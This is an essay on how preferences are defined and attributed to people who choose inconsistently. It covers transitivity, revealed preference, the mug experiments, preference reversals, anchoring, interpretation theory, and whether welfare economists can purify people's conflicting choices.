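# Attributing preferences to inconsistent people, and choosing between experienced and remembered well-being

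## What a preference is, and what consistency requires of it

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee or a short commute above a large garden. Economists use preferences to predict what people will buy. They also use them to judge outcomes, since the usual view in economics is that an outcome is good for people insofar as it gives them what they prefer. On that view, anyone who acts for somebody else, such as a doctor, a government or the designer of a recommendation system, can in principle find out what that person prefers and try to bring it about.

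This only works if people have reasonably stable rankings, and there is a lot of evidence that they often don't. People choose differently when the same options are described differently. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to show that people's memories of experiences also don't match how those experiences felt. Philosophers and economists disagree about what it would mean to serve such people, and part of the disagreement is about what a preference is.

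### Preferences as a ranking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's own comparative evaluation of options. Since the evaluation is her own, she can prefer the option that is worse for her. Preferring also differs from liking, because she may like both options, or neither, and still prefer one. Economists usually also take a preference to be an evaluation all things considered, so someone who finds a chocolate bar tastier but would rather have an apple for the sake of her health prefers the apple.

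In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) compare a person's preferences to her answers on a long questionnaire. For every pair of options, she marks which one she prefers or that she is indifferent. The completed form records how she orders the options, but not how strongly she feels about them.

A person's answers form a consistent ranking only if they are *complete*, meaning that for any options x and y, she considers x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both (in which case she is indifferent). People's answers are often incomplete, and more thought does not always help. A shopper who has not compared two phones may discover a clear preference once she looks at them. But someone asked whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda may have no answer, and reflection might not produce one.

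*Transitivity* requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A, and a dealer swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, collecting 10 cents each time. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer could repeat the same swaps.

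The argument assumes that she keeps paying however many times she has gone round the cycle, which a real collector might not do. Breaking transitivity also looks reasonable in some cases. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. A person who cannot taste a difference of one grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. So a ban on strict cycles like the collector's is easier to defend than transitivity for every case of indifference.

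Consistency also requires *independence of framing*, which means that the ranking of two options stays the same whatever the frame. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that changes what people choose without changing what they get. It can be hard to decide when people get the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices conflict if the options are described as "apple" and "nothing", but not if taking the apple is described as "taking the last piece of fruit" in the first case and "taking one of two" in the second. Most people would accept the second description because manners are a good reason to care about the difference. An observer who may redescribe options without limit can make any behaviour consistent,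 so the condition rules out behaviour only when combined with a view about which differences matter.

### Why a consistent ranking can become numbers

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. For a finite list, anyone can build one from a complete and transitive ranking. Each option's score is the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If someone ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above a bag of crisps, the apple scores 3, the banana 2 and the crisps 1.

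Transitivity is what makes this work in general. If x is at least as good as y, then x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x cannot score lower. If x is strictly better, it scores higher, because x counts itself and y does not count x. Completeness makes sure that the scores never rank two options that the person herself could not compare. The converse holds too, and *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, states the result as an exact equivalence for finite sets. The stamp collector has no utility function, since hers would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). (Infinite sets of options need a further condition.)

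Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 could just as well be 500, 7 and −2. To measure how much more someone prefers one thing to another, economists need richer evidence, usually her choices between gambles.

Utility in this sense is also not a quantity of pleasure. Earlier economists used the word to mean pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should study only the order of people's preferences. Kahneman later revived the older meaning alongside the newer one and distinguished several kinds of utility.

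### What choices reveal

The most obvious way to learn how someone ranks her options is to watch what she picks. Revealed preference theory began in 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics and work from choices alone. A central condition is that if a person picks x when she could have had y, she does not pick y on another occasion when she could have had x. When her choices pass tests of this kind, an observer can write down a utility function that she behaves as if she were maximising. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct one from a finite record of choices.

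*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) separates this set of tools from the bolder claim that a preference is a pattern in choices and not a state of mind. The standard objection to that claim is that a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences, so the same choice is compatible with many combinations of the two. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Models of consumers usually avoid the problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about what they are buying, which seems reasonable for apples but much less so for pensions.

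*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives two examples of misleading choices. In the first, someone receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks candidate A without reading them, because she likes whatever is on top of the pile. An observer could wrongly conclude that she thinks A is the better candidate. In the second, a person always picks the option that makes her least happy, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb. Her choices are consistent, so a utility function fits them exactly, but it ranks her options in the reverse of the order she would want.

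Hausman (2000) concludes in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should give up the notion of revealed preference. That may be too strong if the aim is to predict demand, since a reliable pattern can be useful whatever causes it. The conclusion is more convincing if the aim is to benefit the person, because the observer then needs to know what she wants, not only what she will do.

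### Mugs and snacks

Some inconsistencies persist even when nobody is misinformed about the options. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. They gave each "seller" a coffee mug and asked whether she would sell it at each of a series of prices up to $9.25. "Choosers" had no mug and said, for each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount in cash. "Buyers" said whether they would buy a mug at each price with their own money.

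The median value of the mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers faced the same possible outcomes, since at any given price each would leave with either a mug or that amount of money. The small gap between choosers and buyers suggests that reluctance to spend explains little of the difference between sellers and buyers. The difference seems to come from sellers' reluctance to give up a mug they already have. A repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, this time with the price tags still on the mugs, produced medians of $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00.

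To test whether the sellers were only bargaining or had misunderstood the procedure, Kahneman and colleagues ran other experiments in which students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a fixed sum. If ownership makes no difference to value, a predictable number of trades should take place. Trading in tokens reached 91 percent of that number, but trading in mugs, pens and binoculars under the same rules averaged 31 percent. The gap between sellers' and buyers' prices persisted when a market was repeated four or five times. It also persisted when the price was drawn at random, so that no answer could influence it. The median price was then $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

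Knetsch had also found the effect without using money. When students received a mug and could swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, 89 percent kept the mug. Of those who started with the chocolate, 10 percent swapped it for the mug. Of those who started with neither and chose between the two, 56 percent took the mug.

Each of these comparisons used different people in each group, so no individual student contradicted herself. But the students were assigned to groups at random, and it is hard to see what besides the frame could explain the difference between the groups. Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism.

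They also disagree about whether anybody has made a mistake. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) grant that being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but point out that this leaves open whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The prices are consistent both with sellers exaggerating a trivial loss and with choosers failing to appreciate a mug until they have held one. Kahneman and colleagues rejected the idea that the effect is a mistake that experience would remove, and took it to be a basic feature of preferences.

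The second experiment, reported in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), varied the time of day at which people chose. It offered 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam a choice between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as crisps and Mars bars, free and delivered one week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. They received their snacks at one of the same two times, independently of when they had chosen. The share who ordered something unhealthy was as follows:

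| Time of delivery | Chose after lunch | Chose in late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 26% | 44% |
| Late afternoon | 56% | 78% |

The rows can reasonably differ, since people want different food when they are hungry. The difference between the columns is puzzling, because today's appetite is no guide to next week's, yet it changed what people ordered for the same delivery time by about 20 percentage points.

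A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier orders. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this change in the same people's choices to the extra weight that people put on the present. Suppose that fruit is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, that a chocolate bar is worth 100 at both times, and that anything not immediate counts for half. At the moment of eating, fruit comes to 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate to 100 + 50 = 150, so people prefer chocolate. When they choose a week ahead, everything is halved, so fruit comes to 112.5 and chocolate to 100, and they prefer fruit.

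The sums describe the reversal but don't settle which choice to respect. Read and van Leeuwen start from the position that the relevant preferences are the ones people will have when the snack arrives. On that view, people who order after lunch for an afternoon when they will be hungry make a mistake by neglecting that later hunger. But the view also implies that everyone who switched from the apple to the Mars bar was right to switch, and plenty of people would say that the apple, chosen the week before, was the right choice.

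Infante and colleagues contrast these cases with energy markets, where customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier of an identical product. Calling that a mistake is fairly safe, because price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's opinion. Mugs and snacks have no such independent ranking, which is the main obstacle to correcting mistaken choices on people's behalf.

### One person and two questions

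Suppose one person, Nora, behaves as both groups of students did. Offered a choice between a mug and cash, she takes the cash if it is $3 or more. Once she owns the mug, she will sell it only for $7 or more. At $5, she therefore takes the money when choosing between the two but keeps the mug when she already owns it, so no single utility function for "mug" and "$5" fits both choices.

The money pump is not much of a threat to her, because a trader would have to buy the mug from her for $7 and could probably sell it back for only about $3. But her inconsistency means that, for any sum between $3 and $7, whoever sets up the choice determines whether she goes home with the mug or the money.

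Suppose a friend can give Nora either a mug or $5, and wants to give her whichever she prefers. The friend first has to ask whether she has a preference between them and, if so, how anyone could identify it from her conflicting choices.

A different problem is deciding which of Nora's evaluations should count when they conflict. Perhaps the mug would please her a little on most mornings, but a year later she would look back on it as clutter, and on reflection she would judge the $5 the better gift. A friend who knew all this would still have to choose between her feelings, her memory and her judgement. Solving one problem need not solve the other. Someone could rank every holiday on offer consistently while relying entirely on fond memories of trips she mostly did not enjoy. And the friend could have a complete record of how Nora feels from moment to moment, yet still might not know whether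 she prefers the mug to the money.

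## Whether an inconsistent person has preferences at all

Nora chooses $5 over a mug when she has neither, but once she owns the mug, she won't sell it for $5. Perhaps she has no preference between them. Some philosophers hold that people have preferences only insofar as their behaviour makes sense as an attempt to satisfy them, so a sufficiently inconsistent person would have none. Similarly, many psychologists have concluded from experiments that people often form a ranking of their options only when someone asks for one.

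### Why interpretation might require rationality

Nobody can observe a want or a belief directly. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the basis of meaning*, considers how someone could understand a speaker whose language she doesn't know. If he says the same words whenever it rains, she can guess that they mean "it is raining", but only by assuming that he believes it is raining. She has to work out his meanings and his beliefs together. Davidson compares this to decision theory, where an observer who sees only a person's choices between bets has to work out both how much that person wants each prize and how likely they think it is.

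Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things and mostly consistent, and looks for the meanings, beliefs and desires that fit. Davidson thought that without this assumption there would be nothing to interpret. He compared interpretation to measuring length. Numbers can represent the lengths of rods only because "longer than" is transitive among rods, and he thought that choices without a similar order would not express preferences.

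In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. The facts include the mass and charge of each of his particles and what his body would do in other circumstances. One of Lewis's constraints is that Karl's behaviour should serve the desires attributed to him, given the beliefs attributed to him. Another, which Lewis also called charity, is that these should be roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place.

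Someone who takes what Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance* towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to save its queen, though she knows nothing about its program. In Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is just being something whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail.

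These ideas suggest the following argument:

1. A person has a determinate preference for x over y only if every acceptable interpretation of her behaviour attributes it to her, and at least one interpretation is acceptable.
2. An interpretation is acceptable only if it makes her largely rational, meaning that her preferences are mostly consistent and she mostly acts on them.
3. For some people, no interpretation does this.
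4. So those people have no determinate preferences.

The argument is valid, but it is hard to find anyone it applies to. Nora orders coffee, catches buses and would rather sell her mug for $9 than for $8, and an interpreter could easily make sense of nearly everything she does. At most, the argument might apply to how she ranks the mug and $5. Whichever way an interpreter ranks them, one of her choices looks like a mistake, so perhaps she has no preference between them. But charity as Davidson and Lewis describe it applies to a person's attitudes as a whole, and it allows for mistakes about particular pairs.

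### Interpreting people who make mistakes

Stephen Stich objected to the second premise. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), he pointed to experiments in which people make systematic reasoning errors. Many people, for instance, judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. We can understand what these people believe, even though their beliefs cannot all be right. We attribute irrational beliefs all the time, and psychologists could hardly describe reasoning errors without doing so.

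The same is true of preferences. The money pump works only if the stamp collector has her cyclical preferences. If the cycle meant she had no preferences, the dealer would have nothing to exploit.

In their exchange, Stich and Dennett discuss a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. The customer can see that the boy wanted to give the right change and got it wrong. Dennett replied that there may still be no fact about exactly what the boy believed. He might have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the coins in his hand came to 13 cents, or nothing so definite. That seems right, but Dennett still concedes that the boy wanted to give the right change. An interpreter can therefore be sure what someone wants without knowing what went wrong when they acted on it.

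McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, gives another argument against charity. He argues that if interpretation guaranteed that people's beliefs were mostly true, traditional sceptical worries about the external world could not arise, which is absurd. This counts mainly against the demand that beliefs be true, and less against the demand that preferences be consistent, which is the one that matters for Nora.

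In *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy had already proposed replacing charity with a *principle of humanity*, under which interpreters should assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as their own are. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is out in the garden, and he is one. An interpreter trying to make Paul right will take him to mean the man in the garden, whereas one trying to make him understandable will take him to mean the man he can see, and to be wrong about him.

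The principle of humanity fits the experimental results better than the principle of charity does. An interpreter who has shopped while hungry can understand why office workers who choose in the late afternoon order more crisps for next week. But the principle seems to make what someone wants depend on who is interpreting her. Stich later made this point, arguing that people whose minds worked very differently from ours might be impossible for us to interpret yet perfectly intelligible to each other. An interpreter who means to help Nora can also easily slip from the reasonable assumption that her mind works like their own to the assumption that she shares their taste in mugs.

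Lewis later changed his account in a way that reduces the problem. In the 1983 postscripts to the paper, he wrote that he had presented the account too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If Karl is human, an interpreter can also look at what an inner state usually does in other people. A state that normally leads people to seek warmth could then count as a desire for warmth in Karl even if, through some fault, it makes him open the window. So an individual could behave very irrationally and still have determinate wants, as long as most members of his kind behave sensibly.

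Christopher Cherniak argues in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that to have a given set of beliefs and desires, a person must take some of the actions that make sense given them, but need not take all of them. He also argues that nobody could meet a much higher standard, so if having beliefs required full consistency, no one would have any. Using a truth table to check whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent takes 2¹³⁸ lines. Even a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish in 20 billion years.

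Cherniak's standard is vague, since "some" could cover almost anything, but Nora and the participants in these experiments easily meet it. So the argument from interpretation gives little reason to doubt that ordinary people have preferences. It leaves open whether they have a preference between every two options they might be offered.

### Preferences made on the spot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for pairs of bets for which people would choose one but put a higher price on the other. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were $3.95 and $3.94.

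In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the imaginary bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these students, 127 (73 percent) reversed every time, meaning that whenever they had chosen the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the riskier one. On a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), they rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed as when they didn't, so they were not indifferent when they chose.

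In the second experiment, other students gave the highest price they would pay for a bet, again without playing. In the third, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They saw each pair three times, and before the last choice the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and encouraged them to change anything that did not reflect how they felt. The percentages below come from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report:

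| Experiment | Safer bet chosen: share with a higher price on the riskier one | Riskier bet chosen: share with a higher price on the safer one |
|---|---|---|
| 1: selling prices, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2: buying prices, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3: selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

If people were only being careless, the two columns should look much more alike. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so other features matter more. The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected the prices people gave but had almost no relation to their choices. The relative size of the losses affected their choices but not their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found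 reversals again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Lichtenstein pointed out the conflict to one student, and the transcript survives. He had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600, but priced the safer bet at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. She took him through a money pump, in which he bought the riskier bet for 550, swapped it for the safer one and sold that for 401, losing 149 points. He laughed and agreed that his answers did not fit together. But he wouldn't cut the riskier bet's price below 400, because he thought it was worth more, and he still said he would be happier playing the safer one.

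He may have had no single ranking of the bets, only two sincere reactions to two different questions. But he also said that 550 was about right because he had roughly a one in three chance of winning, and a third of 1,600 is 533. Perhaps he treated the request for a price as an arithmetic problem, forgot about the possible loss, and had preferred the safer bet all along. One interview can't settle this, but it suggests that some reversals happen because people answer a slightly different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask.

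Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an unrelated number could change how much people would pay for goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then gave the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

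Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. A price of $25 is inside both ranges, so whether she accepts it for the ordinary wine is fairly arbitrary. If she says yes, she must then value the better wine at more than $25 to be consistent. From then on her answers look orderly, and an observer might conclude that she had a ranking from the start. If this is right, passing the consistency tests of revealed preference theory is weaker evidence of a stable preference than it appears, since people could pass by remembering their earlier answers.

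Students who knew a product's price only vaguely might have taken the number as a hint, so other experiments used unpleasant noises, which have no market price. In one, 90 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a noise and said whether they would hear it again for a sum set by the first three digits of their social security number. Those with higher numbers later asked for an average of $5.76 to hear more of it, compared with $3.55 for the rest. But the number made no difference to how the students ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. It had changed the dollar value they gave the noise without measurably changing how bad they thought it was.

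Anchoring results have held up unevenly. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds a large effect across all kinds of judgement, but a smaller effect or none when the number is random or people have an incentive to answer well. In Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die to set the first price for a bottle of wine, so they had little reason to take it as a hint about the wine's value. Those who rolled high numbers then asked for only about 5 percent more than those who rolled low ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some reported failures are disputed. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the results of one were entirely consistent with the original. It seems safest to conclude that people are often unsure what something is worth to them in money and will rely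 on whatever looks relevant. Preference reversals are better evidence that people construct preferences, because they don't depend on anyone being swayed by a random number.

### Evaluations in the mind or patterns in choice

Whether a constructed preference is a preference at all depends partly on what preferences are. Hausman, who wants economists to give up revealed preference, argued in a 2012 book that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks options, subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them, and total because it takes into account everything the person finds relevant to the choice, including moral commitments as well as enjoyment. The evaluation need not be careful or well informed, and it may rest partly on whim.

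Hausman argues that economists need preferences of this kind, even if they don't admit it. In a game, one player's best move depends on how she ranks outcomes that only the other player can bring about, so she can't reveal that ranking by choosing between them. Similarly, a voter does not choose who wins, but her preference about who wins explains her vote.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks instead that the preferences in formal models describe what a person chooses or would choose. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she likes the taste of coffee more, but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. This is a good explanation, and it mentions only simple attitudes to taste and nerves. To find a consistent ranking that fits all her mornings, he would have to rank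 far more detailed options, such as coffee on a day when she has no meeting, she is not in a hurry and there is enough left for him. Thoma doubts that she has an evaluation of each of these in her head. Often she may weigh her simple attitudes against each other and end up with only a choice. An observer can then use the preferences that describe her choices to infer the simple attitudes behind them.

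Thoma's approach also covers creatures that choose consistently without much reflection, including rats and pigeons, to which researchers have successfully applied decision theory. The usual difficulty for it is false beliefs, as when a person eats wasabi thinking it is avocado. Thoma accepts in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that the observer must describe the options as the person sees them, but argues that preference can still be defined in terms of choice.

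Hausman has two main replies. First, any model can leave out meetings and sore throats when they don't matter, whether it places preferences in the mind or in behaviour. Second, most of the choices Thoma needs are hypothetical. Saying that someone would choose toast if she believed it was on offer attributes to her a disposition that depends on a belief, and Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental state. Thoma agrees that models can simplify, but answers in her *Reply to Hausman* (2023) that the description of the options that best fits a person's choices may not be the one that best fits her thoughts. She would find the pattern in the choices first and then ask what explains it.

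Others base their answer on what the concept of preference is used for. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real mental phenomena, which science may posit just as it posits electrons. Okasha (2015) agrees that the mental reading is better for describing people, but argues that decision theory needs the behavioural one when it is used to work out how people ought to choose.

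A purely behavioural description is not enough for a friend trying to help Nora. It can make her choices consistent by treating "a mug I own" and "a mug I don't own" as different things, but the friend still wouldn't know whether owning the mug changes how good it is for her or only how she reacts to losing it. The right question, as on Hausman's account, is whether Nora has an overall evaluation of the two gifts. Thoma's doubt is a good reason not to assume that she does. Nora might like the mug, like the money and dislike giving things up, without ever having combined these attitudes into an overall evaluation.

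### No preference, several, or one that is hard to find

When people call someone's preferences inconsistent or unclear, they could mean that she has no preference between two options, that several attributions of preference are equally good, or that she has one preference that is hard to identify. Different evidence supports each of these.

If Nora has no preference between the mug and $5, her answers should follow the frame and fail to settle when she thinks longer or considers both frames side by side. If she were instead indifferent at $5, an extra 50 cents should be enough to make her take the money in either frame. But the frame decides her answer anywhere between $3 and $7. That fits a range of acceptable prices, but it also fits a true value of $3 that ownership pushes upwards, so the width of the range is not enough on its own to show that she has no preference. It would also help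 to know whether Nora, having seen all this, still feels that either answer would be wrong.

The claim that several attributions are equally good comes from philosophers of interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the thesis that no single way of assigning meanings and beliefs is uniquely correct. On one reading of Nora, the mug is worth $3 to her and the higher price is the mistake. On another, it is worth $7 to her and the lower price is the mistake. For the thesis to apply, the two readings would have to remain tied given everything that Lewis allows an interpreter to know about Karl, including how his brain works and how others like him behave. Fitting her choices equally well isn't enough, since some other fact might decide between them. Davidson thought such ties were harmless, like the choice between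 Fahrenheit and Celsius. But the warmer of two days is the same on both scales, whereas the present Nora would rather have depends on which reading we choose.

To show that Nora has one preference that is hard to find, someone would need an independent reason to discount one of her answers. The best evidence would be a specific mistake that she disowns when she sees it, after which her choices and prices consistently agree. The boy with the lemonade stand would presumably hand over the missing 2 cents if he saw his mistake. The student with the bets saw the problem and still did not want to change either answer, so his case is much less clear.

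All three claims could be true of the same person about different things. The business students seem to have had no settled price for a keyboard, but nearly all of them valued it above the trackball, so anyone deciding which of the two to give them could have used that preference.

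## Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices

Nora's friend wants to give her whichever is better for her, the mug or $5, but some of her choices favor the mug and others the money. Governments and pension funds face the same difficulty with millions of people. Economists usually infer people's *welfare*, or how well off they are, from their choices. When those choices conflict, an economist can try to correct them, rely only on the ones that agree, or consider what options people have instead of ranking outcomes.

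### Correcting people's choices

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front, so any arrangement she chooses will influence what people eat. Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food to make customers better off, "as judged by themselves". She can't infer this judgement from their choices, because those choices change with the arrangement. So Thaler and Sunstein appeal to what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

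Hausman calls this approach *preference purification*. As Infante and colleagues describe it, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Find choices that conflict, although the difference between the situations gives the person no good reason to choose differently.
2. Attribute the conflict to an error, such as inattention, missing information, poor reasoning or weak self-control.
3. Work out what she would have chosen without the error.
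4. Treat that as her true preference, and count her as better off when she gets it.

Some economists use a formal model to work out the error-free choice. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers were inconsistent. Bleichrodt and colleagues fit prospect theory to the answers. This theory describes how people actually choose between gambles, and it allows for people weighing losses more heavily than gains and distorting probabilities. The economists then remove both effects, and the doctor chooses as the patient would under expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

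The same method would work on Nora. Suppose the mug is really worth v to her, and she weighs giving something up λ times as much as gaining it. She values the mug at $3 as a chooser and $7 as an owner, so v = $3 and λ is about 2.3. Setting λ to 1 removes the extra weight on losses and leaves a mug worth $3, so the friend should give her the $5. Suppose instead that the mug is really worth $7 and that people undervalue things they have never owned. Then Nora values the mug at only three sevenths of its worth when she is a chooser, and correcting for this means the friend should give her the mug. Both models fit her choices exactly, a small example of a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later formalized as a theorem.

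Purification is easier to justify when the error concerns a fact. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin look at bets for money and assume only that people prefer more money and better odds. If someone's bets imply that she thinks an event happens half the time, and it actually happens a tenth of the time, they work out what she would have chosen with the right figure. Her belief can be checked against the facts, as can a choice of energy tariff, but the choices about mugs cannot.

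### The inner rational agent

Purification also requires people's error-free preferences to be the same in every frame. If the cafeteria director could remove all her customers' errors and found that they still wanted whatever was at the front, she still wouldn't know which arrangement served their preferences best. Infante and colleagues point out that Thaler and Sunstein assume this won't happen but never argue that it won't. Infante and colleagues think this assumption treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell of attention, memory and appetite distorts them before the person acts on them.

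Nobody in this debate thinks that such an agent literally exists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to Hausman, that they mean an assumed capacity to reach consistent judgements by reasoning without error. They object that the best psychological theories do not need to assume this capacity. Prominent food gets more attention, and people give more weight to whatever they attend to. This explains why customers take the cake when the cake is in front and the fruit when the fruit is in front. Calling one of these distributions of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

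Infante and colleagues question whether people would choose consistently even if they reasoned perfectly. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But no known calculation shows from these facts which option is better overall, so his reasoning may not settle the question. He still feels drawn to the more prominent option, and it is hard to name a principle of reasoning that he would break by taking it. If rationality required a fixed ranking, he would have to pick one arbitrarily, and there would be little reason to treat that ranking as something Joe secretly wanted.

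Infante and colleagues make the same point with the case of the statistician Leonard Savage, who purified his own preferences. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, which economists call the Allais paradox. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2.5 million a utility of v, the first preference requires 1 > 0.10v + 0.89, so 0.11 > 0.10v. The second requires 0.10v > 0.11, which contradicts the first.

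Savage found that he had both preferences, although he had helped to develop the theory. He then imagined that a draw from 100 tickets decided every prize. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the other 11 matter. Both choices come down to whether he would swap a sure $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had only added a third choice and trusted his reaction to it more than his reactions to the other two. That is a sensible way to decide, but someone else could reflect just as carefully and keep the second preference while giving up the first.

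Hausman accepts that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. He thinks preferences are often good evidence of what makes a life go well, though he does not think that satisfying them is what makes it go well. In his version of the cafeteria, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts about a real person are enough to show that Joe would prefer the fruit if he were not making a mistake.

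Infante and colleagues answer by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks that a good life has room for some spontaneity. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. When he is hungry in the cafeteria, he judges that the cake is worth it, and he would have regretted not bringing enough money to buy one. Asking him which judgment reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

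This works for the Joe they describe, but Hausman's Joe may be different. If he regrets the cake whenever he thinks about it, even when he is hungry again, and never regrets the fruit, his regrets are good evidence that the fruit is better for him, and we don't need a theory of perfect reasoning to say so. How often people's regrets are this one-sided is an empirical question. Hausman also suggests using experiments that present the options without bias to find out what people prefer, but that looks much harder. For instance, when people's choices between bets conflict with the prices they put on them, neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

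### Several ways of being consistent

Thoma (2020) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that preference purification faces a dilemma. If purified preferences are already in people's minds, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement. That is sometimes true of people on diets, but hardly of people who make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. If purified preferences are only the ones people would have in better circumstances, it is unclear why they should count as people's own. A person might have no wish to read if she knew everything ever published, but that doesn't show that reading is a waste of time for her now.

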